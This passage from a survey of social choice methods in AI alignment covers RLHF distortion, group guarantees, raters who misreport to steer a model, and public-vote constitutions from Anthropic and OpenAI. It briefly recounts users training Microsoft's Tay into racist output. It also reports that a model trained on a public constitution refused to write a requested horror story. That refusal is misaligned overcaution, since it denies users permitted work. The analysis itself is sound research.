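$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \eta\,\bigl(L\,W(x)-\ell\,W(y)\bigr),$$

where $L=\tfrac14$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, and $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$ is its average slope up to the largest possible gap. Now let the Nash chatbot play against the chatbot with the highest average benefit, $\pi^{\text{best}}$. Raters prefer no rival to the Nash chatbot, so the left side is at least zero on average. Therefore $L\,W(\pi^{\text{Nash}})\ge \ell\,W(\pi^{\text{best}})$, and the best chatbot can be better by a factor of at most $L/\ell$, which is exactly the unavoidable loss.

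A reward model does worse than Nash learning. Without the penalty, RLHF gives all the probability to the Borda winner. The proof for that case has to use the inequality twice, once to relate the winner to the typical answer in the data and once to relate the typical answer to the best one. The resulting upper limit on distortion is $(L/\ell)^2$, which grows like $\eta^2$. Gölz and colleagues also found examples where the distortion is about $\eta$, twice that of Nash learning, but nobody has closed the gap between these examples and the upper limit.

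| Sharpness $\eta$ | Chance that a rater picks the better answer when the gap is 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for a reward model without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Another model on the list could in principle give users about $\eta$ times as much benefit on average as the top-ranked model.

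### Does RLHF fail badly with the penalty?

In practice developers do use the penalty, and Gölz and colleagues found that it can make RLHF much worse. They proved that the penalty is equivalent to a limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, and analysed it in that form. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best chatbot within the limit, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

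The construction uses three answers, A, B and C. In an example with $\eta=10$, almost all raters value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while three in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all comparisons of A or B in the dataset are against C, which nearly always wins. B beats C about 3.5 times in 10,000 because of its few supporters, while A does so about 2.7 times, so the reward model ranks B above A.

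This would do no harm if the chatbot could answer C. But suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. The limit then lets the chatbot switch between A and B but not to C. RLHF moves it to B, whose average benefit is less than 1/300 of A's. Nash learning moves it to A, because it compares only the answers the chatbot can give, and 73% of raters prefer A to B.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such failures are not inherent in RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. In the example, C dominates the comparisons but hardly ever appears in the starting model's output. Oko and colleagues measured this mismatch by $R$, the largest ratio of an answer's frequency in the comparison data to its frequency in the starting model's output. For a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores, they found that the distortion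 grows roughly like $\eta\log R$ over a representative range of penalty strengths, so a thousandfold mismatch contributes a factor of only about 7. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant times $\eta$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about where the comparisons come from, and Gölz and colleagues had left this matched case open. If developers ask raters to compare answers that the starting model has just written, the frequencies match and RLHF is reasonably safe by this measure. If they reuse comparisons of another model's answers, the frequencies can differ greatly. In the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for the 2026 ICML conference, Oko and colleagues call the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". However, Gölz and colleagues also proved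 that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed $\eta$, when the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. This can happen if a developer deliberately pairs certain answers more often than others.

For someone who cares about average benefit, the reply considerably weakens the case for replacing reward models. Nash learning still has the better guarantee and doesn't depend on how the developer collected the comparisons, but developers who collect new comparisons have less to gain from Nash learning.

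### Guarantees for groups

A chatbot can do well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance, such as older users or people with children. The chatbot is allowed to give different answers to different people, which is realistic for services whose users have accounts.

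If no one belonged to two groups, the developer could run Nash learning separately in each. But 20 overlapping groups allow up to a million combinations of memberships, most with few raters. The researchers' method instead keeps one lottery for each group. When a rater arrives, the program blends the lotteries of all the rater's groups, collects one comparison, and uses it to update each of those lotteries. The final chatbot averages the blends from all of training.

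With enough raters, each group's distortion falls to at most the level that Nash learning guarantees for the population as a whole. Each group's distortion is measured against the single lottery that would suit that group best. The number of raters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although a small group requires more raters overall. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. If all members of a group have the same favourite answer and the penalty still allows that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

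Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the second set of ratings while playing 16 personas. The program received one comparison per rater, derived from the ratings, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure the benefit. The table shows the distortion for whichever group did worst.

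| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, Nash learning gave the worst-off group less benefit than a random choice would have. It raised the average benefit over the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Choosing at random did badly on the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were false.

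The tests were small and involved no language model training, and the researchers selected the groups after looking at a sample of the ratings. The method also requires the developer to know which groups each user belongs to, and it provides no separate guarantee for a group the developer leaves off the list.

Max-min training is a simpler way to protect groups. The developer trains the chatbot to make the worst result for any group as good as possible. This can miss improvements for one group that would harm no other. Suppose one group can never get more than 0.3 from any answer, while a second group could get 0.9. A chatbot that gives both groups 0.3 already satisfies the max-min goal, so training need not improve the second group's answers. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by comparing each group's result with the best it could get.

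Max-min training is one of several goals that favour equality. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but max-min training and a rule that multiplies people's benefits together both select the first answer. However, one comparison per rater does not give enough information to determine which answer either rule would select.

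### Several reward models and a second question

A developer can also preserve the disagreement among raters instead of resolving it. "Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment" (2025) proposes fitting a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher, and likewise for every other pair. The method does not require sorting raters into groups first.

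In the example with five raters, two reward models are enough. One ranks A>B>C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks B>C>A and has a weight of 0.4. If the developer trains a chatbot on each and picks one at random for every request, users get A 60% of the time and B 40%. Nash learning would always give them A. The ensemble behaves like a random ballot, which gives minorities a share of the answers but sometimes produces one that most people dislike. The developer could instead show users several answers, or let them choose the version they prefer.

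But the shares of votes do not always determine the ensemble. Suppose half the raters rank A>B>C and half rank C>B>A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. Every pair would also split 50–50 if half ranked A>C>B and half ranked B>C>A, but then C would be nobody's favourite. An ensemble fitted to the first population could therefore represent the second instead, and answer half the users' requests with B, which nobody in the first population likes best.

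Asking each rater for a second comparison distinguishes the two populations. If each rater compares A with B and then B with C, those who choose A over B go on to choose B over C in the first population, and C over B in the second. The two-comparison methods that Halpern and colleagues describe assume that raters' preferences depend in a simple way on known features of the answers. The developer also has to know which comparisons came from the same rater, which ordinary training data often don't record.

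More comparisons could also allow a rule to beat the limit of about $\eta/2$, but the rule would have to favour some answers that most raters vote against, such as the college advice that mentions Pell Grants. Gölz and colleagues proved that the limit still applies, however many comparisons each rater makes, to any rule that never gives more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses every head-to-head vote. Both Nash learning and RLHF without the penalty are rules of this kind.

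## Raters who misreport to steer the model

Most guarantees for the methods described so far assume that raters report honestly. But people who know that their ratings shape a chatbot may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three raters each say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ideals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the developer averages honest reports, the chatbot's bluntness is 0.43. If the third rater reports 1.0, the average rises to 0.57, much closer to what she wants. The first rater can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 0.5. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, even though the first and third raters' reports are false.

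The median is 0.5 whether the third rater reports 0.6 or 1.0. Taking the median is strategyproof whenever preferences are single-peaked, as they are here. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that a rule that treats voters alike and uses only their ideal points is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when it takes the median of those points and some fixed points chosen beforehand. With two fixed points at 0, for example, the median of the five numbers is the lowest of the three reports, so the rater who wants the least bluntness always decides.

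### Medians with more than one quality

Answers differ in many qualities, and a developer can take the median of the raters' weights for each quality separately. But this can fail with as few as two qualities. Suppose three raters give humour and detail these weights:

| | Humour | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 2 |

If every answer is funny or detailed but not both, the chatbot gives the detailed one, although two of the three raters prefer the funny one. Rater 1 can change this by claiming not to care about detail. The median for detail then falls to 0, and she gets the funny answer.

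The lie is pointless if the chatbot can combine the qualities freely, because it then gives answers that are both funny and detailed, which rater 1 likes best. Each quality is decided by a separate vote on whether to have as much or as little of it as possible, and a rater who wants more of a quality never gains by claiming to want less. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) relies on this kind of independence for its median-based method. This assumption is demanding, since a detailed answer also takes longer to read, and a cautious answer to a medical question often leaves something out.

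### What one dishonest rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues first showed that existing methods for combining different raters' preferences reward lying. Suppose answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while B is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. A method that maximizes total benefit picks A. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike the quality that rater 2 values, A seems worth nothing to rater 1, and the method picks B.

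Rater 1 can also use a similar lie to steer max-min training, which picks the option that is best for whoever is worst off. If B is worth 0.375 to rater 2 instead of nothing, max-min training still picks A when both raters are honest. If rater 1 falsely reports that A is worth nothing to her, it switches to B because she then appears to be the worst off under A.

A single rater who lies can wipe out almost all of the total benefit. Suppose 100 raters each gain 1 from answer A, while another rater gains only 0.01 from answer B. B also has an unusual layout that nobody cares about. The last rater claims that this layout is worth 101 to her, so the program picks B, and the total benefit falls from 100 to 0.01. She lies about the layout because the answers barely differ in the quality she really likes, so exaggerating her interest in that quality would achieve little. This works only if the program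 lets one rater's weights count for as much as everyone else's combined, so a tighter cap on each rater's weights would limit the damage.

Ruling out lies completely can also greatly reduce the benefit a method delivers. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case deliver only $1/k$ of the achievable benefit. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Gibbard's later version for rules that use chance. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and all of them value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice has a total value of 99. Letting one rater decide, chosen in advance or at random, is strategyproof but gives a total of 1. A vote between two options fixed in advance can also be strategyproof, but when there are many options, those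 two will rarely include the one that everybody likes.

### A learner based on medians

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose avoids this worst case because it assumes that the qualities of answers can vary independently. The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps.

1. The program fits a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons.
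2. It marks out a region around each set, containing the other weights that are plausible given the data. The region shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. For each chatbot the developer could train, the program takes the median weight for each quality and calculates a score. It repeats this for every combination of plausible weights and keeps the lowest score.
4. It selects the chatbot whose lowest score is highest.

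If the program knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying, whatever the others did. In practice it has to estimate them from noisy comparisons, and an error can turn a positive median into a negative one. This leaves raters a small incentive to misreport. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a lie gains a rater no more than a constant times

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

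where $d$ is the number of qualities, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa$ is large if the rater's comparisons cover some qualities poorly. A hundred times as many comparisons would therefore cut the possible gain to about a tenth.

The guarantee for average benefit is harder to use. The loss is at most about $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$, leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage. The first term comes from using medians instead of averages, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows with the number of raters. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. In Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, 2,387 people made about 57 comparisons each. With numbers like these, the bound is far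 too loose to be useful, although the method may do much better than the bound.

The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more raters join, which happens if opinions are spread symmetrically. If 70% of raters give a quality a weight of −1 and 30% give it 10, the median stays at −1 however many raters there are, while the average is 2.3. The students who need to hear about Pell Grants are like that 30%.

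### Why random dictatorship appears in RLHF

Under random dictatorship, also called the random ballot, one rater drawn by lot decides the outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that RLHF is close to this rule.

The paper describes a chatbot by its impact on people instead of by its internal parameters. Suppose each question $z$ has two possible answers, whose qualities differ by $\alpha_z$, and the chatbot gives the first with probability $p_z$. The chatbot's impact is the average over all questions of

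$$\alpha_z\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right).$$

A chatbot's impact is a list of numbers, one for each quality, that measures how much more of that quality people get than if the chatbot had tossed a coin. A person's benefit is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that quality. A lottery over several chatbots is therefore worth exactly as much to everybody as a single chatbot with the same average impact.

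In these terms, a rule is strategyproof exactly when each rater in effect gets their favorite impact from a menu that only the other raters' reports can change. One way to achieve this is to hold a separate vote on each question and count only which answer each rater prefers. Exaggerating how much they care then has no effect, and voting for the answer they like less can only hurt them.

If 60% of raters prefer the first answer to a question, the chatbot could give that answer 60% of the time. On average, this has the same effect as a random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and copies that rater's choice. A single model that varies its answers can give each rater the same average benefit as the random draw, or come as close to it as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to draw a rater.

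In this model, ordinary RLHF has the same effect as copying a random rater's answer to each question. If raters always chose the answer they preferred, nobody could gain by misreporting. But people answer inconsistently when they barely care, and then they can always gain by exaggerating. Suppose one of 100 raters slightly prefers A to B and picks A 60% of the time when she answers honestly. By picking A every time, she can make the chatbot give A about 0.4 percentage points more often, at no loss to herself.

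The result applies to a chatbot that reproduces the raters' frequencies on the kinds of question they judged. Training strongly towards high scores brings the chatbot's choices closer to those of the Borda count. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that, under the Borda count, a voter can easily compute a false ballot that gets them a better outcome.

Random dictatorship can also lose nearly all the achievable benefit when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The researchers found only limited losses in data on kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the losses were smaller where people agreed more. In Community Alignment, however, random dictatorship, RLHF and the rule that maximizes average benefit each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. The researchers can prevent such harm by setting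 a minimum benefit for everyone and giving extra weight to those who would fall below it. But like max-min training, this tempts raters to exaggerate harms to gain more influence.

### Learning from what people do

People often have to give something up to mislead a model through their actions, whereas raters give up nothing by submitting a false rating. An assistance game models a robot that serves a person whose preferences it has to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which the robot watches several people act, infers what they want, and then acts on behalf of them all. These people may act misleadingly to influence what the robot learns.

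The researchers simulated two people who each walked a route across a grid of 30 squares. The robot inferred a single set of preferences from both routes together. When their preferences overlapped, the second person did best by walking the route she liked most, but when their preferences conflicted, a computer search found a misleading route that served her better.

In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that such routes are easy to calculate, so computational hardness gives no protection here. With a common family of learning methods, the robot's behaviour matches the average of what it has seen. A person can therefore work out what to demonstrate by multiplying the result she wants by the number of people and subtracting the sum of the others' demonstrations. In the bluntness example, the third rater would calculate 3 × 0.6 − (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.1, so the best she can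 do is report 1.0.

Their remedy, which they call a collegial mechanism, is to learn from actions whose consequences people have to live with. Suppose three people vote by plurality, with ties broken at random, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and is worth 0.4, so she lies. But if each person votes by using an option, and benefits from it immediately as well as from the winner, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly.

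Across all possible values for three options, this change reduces the share of cases where lying can help a person from a third to a ninth. Honesty is always best if people care enough about the direct results of their own actions compared with what the robot does later. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually have little or no reason to care about the direct results, because they do not have to use the answers they choose. A developer could instead learn from the drafts that people edit and send under their own names.

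But even honest actions may reveal only people's favourites. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, neither chooses the middle option, even though its total value is the highest. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot reward each person only for actions that person hasn't chosen before. Since the robot may stop at any time, people start with their favourite and choose the rest in order of preference, revealing a full ranking. With $M$ options, the resulting distortion grows no faster than $\sqrt{M\log M}$.

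Payments can also discourage misreporting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, each participant pays the amount by which their participation reduces the others' benefit. Suppose one firm values version P of a shared model at 5, while two others value version Q at 3 and 1. P wins by 5 to 4. If the firm that values Q at 3 claims to value it at 5, Q wins, but that firm has to pay 4 for something worth 3 to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite proposals to apply mechanism design to fine-tuning with several reward models and to combining models for online advertising. For complicated auctions, some researchers train neural networks to set the payments and penalize the networks when participants could profit by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the search for profitable lies can miss some, so a mechanism may look truthful in training but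 still reward lies that the search missed. Payments suit firms better than the public, because what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as on how much they care.

### Changing who is counted

A strategyproof rule protects only against false reports from a fixed group of people. If someone recruits two more raters whose true ideal for bluntness is 0.9, the median rises from 0.5 to 0.6 without anyone lying. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) covers this and other kinds of manipulation under the headings of standing, measurement and aggregation, which come from Baum's earlier work.

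The designers themselves can use some of these methods. They can give a say only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people to their own advantage, as politicians do when they gerrymander districts. They can also look through the ethically defensible designs and pick the one that gives the result they want. Outsiders can hack the system or persuade its designers to change it.

Others can change the population instead of the design. They can intimidate rivals into staying away, tell them the wrong day to vote, or force them to adopt a different culture. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills the first country's people so that only its own values remain. If AI systems themselves got a vote, someone could win by copying the software onto more machines. People can also misstate their own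 values in ratings or in instructions to an AI that represents them.

Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts the result the way the actor wants, including moral education and the campaign for women's suffrage. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they cannot leave this to a vote, just as they cannot leave the decision about whose views count to one. Baum acknowledges that few AI systems of this kind were in use in 2024, and those mostly for research, and his examples of mass killing concern much more powerful AI. The milder cases are closer to current practice, since a developer that hires all its raters through one online platform has decided whose views count, even if it didn't mean to favour anyone.

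### Evidence from real users

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and designed it to learn from users' tweets. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its conversation. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters sent both extreme messages and extreme numbers of them, so they exaggerated and also had more than their share of votes. The researchers believe this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the sender. But the pranksters were members of the public having fun, so the case is better evidence about open feedback than about hired raters.

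Errors in rating data are weaker evidence of deliberate misreporting. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) found substantial noise in Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and removing the suspected errors improved training. But a label that looks wrong can also come from haste, unclear instructions or an honest minority opinion, and the cause can't be identified from the label alone.

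A hired rater among thousands has little to gain from lying and may not know how the developer will use the ratings. Organized groups have more to gain, as do people with a large share of the votes, such as the three staff members in Pittsburgh who together held nearly half.

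## AI constitutions written with public votes

A developer can let people vote on the rules a chatbot should follow, whereas the raters in the previous cases only judged answers one at a time. Anthropic made this practical in December 2022 with Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI applying written principles does part of the raters' work. The language model writes two answers to a request, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle drawn at random from a list, and the developer trains a reward model on many such picks. Anthropic calls the list a constitution. It is written in ordinary language, so people who know nothing about machine learning can read it and propose changes.

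In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, had about 1,000 Americans write and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

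### How the participants wrote and voted

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race, which its system did not track. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter excluded a large part of the public the sample was meant to represent.

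Participants used Polis, an online consultation tool that activists and officials in Taiwan had earlier used to work out rules for Uber. Polis shows people short statements by other participants, and they vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each one. They can also add their own statements, in this case after casting 30 votes. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers started the process with 21 seed statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without seeds, confused participants had proposed things that no constitution could cover. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since 275 statements were eventually on the ballot. Participants were free to reject the seeds and did reject some, but nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, either almost word for word or as part of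 a merged principle, and supplied the wording of about one principle in eight.

Moderators removed roughly three quarters of the submissions because they were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot, in 2023, had no means of reporting anything. The question has become serious now that models working as agents can send emails, but participants could not vote on it.

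### Agreement across groups

To find statements with broad support, Polis first groups participants by how they voted. It treats each person's votes as a list of numbers and uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which these lists differ most, which gives each person a position on a two-dimensional map. A clustering program then divides the map into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average position of its members. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. The total, 1,094, is more than the 1,002 participants Huang and colleagues report elsewhere.

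The group-aware consensus of a statement $s$ is the product of the groups' levels of agreement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),$$

where $P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with $s$. The researchers' cutoff turned out to be 0.723. Consider two imaginary statements:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Group-aware consensus |
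|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 99% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The first statement has more supporters, but only the second gets into the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes constitutions because the public can debate them more easily than raters' choices, but objects that this process is a "kind of rule by the majority".

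The objection is only partly right. Under this cutoff, about a tenth of the participants could block a statement if they all belonged to the smaller group, even if everyone else agreed with it. But a minority too small or scattered to form a group lacks this protection, and no minority can add a principle that the others oppose. A developer who wanted minorities to be able to add principles could select statements so that each sizeable group gets a proportional share.

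The measure also violates a form of Arrow's independence condition. A person's votes on other statements help determine their group, so those votes can change whether a given statement passes even if nobody changes their vote on it.

Selecting for consensus also leaves out the questions people most need decided. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the constitution has no principle on which comes first. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the remaining principles.

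Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate them. The software estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters who share its viewpoint, subtracts that part, and publishes the note only if enough support remains. A note that only one political side likes therefore stays hidden, however many people on that side rate it helpful.

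### From statements to training principles

The researchers selected the statements with the highest consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would work without adjustments. The cutoff was not based on how much agreement a principle needs to be legitimate, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true reference point for it.

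They then merged similar statements by hand to avoid the problem of near-copies, where an idea gains influence just because many people phrased it in their own way. For example, ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. The AI judge draws principles at random from the final list of 75, so the merging largely determines how much each idea counts. Even after merging, about eight principles concern truth and accuracy, while one concerns privacy.

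Nobody voted on the merged wording. If 85% of people support each of three ideas, as few as 55% may support all three together.

Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction for the AI judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording turned a minimum standard into something to maximize. Another instruction was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the finished model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote one. People who don't want a chatbot to frighten them may still want it to write horror stories on request. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour, so they can connect abstract principles with their results.

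### How the model compared with the standard one

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They used the same data, settings and random seed for both.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
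| Harmlessness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The public constitution did not reduce the model's ability. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is barely statistically significant, and means raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time.

The largest benefit was in social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, which asks questions without enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased than the standard one in all nine categories, including age, gender and race, and improved most on disability. This may be because the public constitution, unlike the standard one, has a principle about people with disabilities.

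Neither model leaned further left or right than the other on a test that compares a model's opinions with those of American political groups. The public model matched every group's opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less closely, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. For example, it explained why the moon landings were real, while the standard model said it had no view.

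These results show that the constitution had an effect, but not that the model followed it. The researchers had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Vague principles, such as the public list's instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities", would be hard to test.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

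OpenAI publishes its intended rules for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey that started with particular answers instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own languages.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

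The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways:

- A reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the AI ranking closer to the participants' rankings.
- A researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For example, participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method can handle far more people, but it depends on how one model interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that this model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. Neither method included asking participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

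OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they clarified that the chatbot may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. They refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because someone could use it to target voters individually on a large scale. Participants also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision.

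The refusal has a reasonable basis, since someone who ranks four answers to one request has no reason to think about what happens when a million people make it. But the refusal also means that the public's view prevailed only where OpenAI had no strong objection. OpenAI also chose the requests, drawing on parts of the Model Spec that it considered open to differing opinions, and said it was less likely to accept changes to the document's highest-ranking rules.

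In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published the participants' criteria as a dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how they combined about 15,000 criteria into scores for answers. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 has the same weight, since no one else saw it and it has only one rating. If such scores were ever used to steer a model, participants would have a reason to write their own criteria and give them the maximum rating.

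A shorter version removes open conflicts by keeping at most four compatible criteria for each request. For a request about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

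In a follow-up test, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in just over 60% of comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's overall order in about 75% of comparisons. The researchers determined that order with a Borda count, which here meant averaging each answer's position in the participants' rankings.

### Can a sample stand for everyone?

Both projects asked a small number of people about a small number of issues. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies when such a sample can represent a whole population. In the simplest version, every issue has two possible outcomes. A voting rule takes votes, each from a random person on a random issue, and picks an outcome for every issue, including those with no votes in the sample.

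Qiu measures a set of decisions by how often it matches a random person's opinion on a random issue. The danger is that a rule picks decisions that suit the sample but not the population. This is more likely when it has many combinations of decisions to choose from. The VC dimension, $d$, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of issues on which the available combinations include every pattern of yes and no. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every combination's match with the sample is within $\epsilon$ of its match with the population if the number of votes is at least

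$$\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,d\left(\log d+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The combination that does best in the sample is then within $2\epsilon$ of the best one for the population, because the sample can overrate the first by $\epsilon$ and underrate the second by $\epsilon$.

If a constitution could include or omit each of 275 statements independently, $d$ would be 275. Ignoring the constant and the logarithms, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would require 27,500 votes and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 would require 110,000. Anthropic's experiment had 38,252. The omitted factors matter, so these figures show only how quickly the number of votes needed grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Voting on principles appears to need far fewer votes than voting on a chatbot's behaviour directly, because a chatbot that can answer every request differently is far more flexible than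 a page of rules. The drawback is that voting on principles leaves the application of the rules to the model.

Sampling error was also large for individual statements. If participants' votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements got about 140 votes, about 50 of them from the smaller group. The consensus score of a statement near the cutoff of 0.723 would then have a standard error of about 0.05. Half of all statements scored above 0.70, so chance probably decided whether many of them were included.

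More votes would reduce this error but would not correct a biased choice of issues. Qiu assumes that issues come up at random, in proportion to their importance. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the issues depended on the participants, seed statements and moderators, and in OpenAI's experiment, staff chose the requests.

Larger samples don't get around Arrow's theorem either. Qiu proves that when issues have three or more possible outcomes and any combination of decisions is allowed, no sample-based rule can satisfy probabilistic versions of the Pareto and independence conditions and a convergence condition together. In a second theorem, for cases where the decision on one issue limits the decisions on others, Qiu traces the impossibility to a cyclic structure like the one behind Condorcet's paradox.

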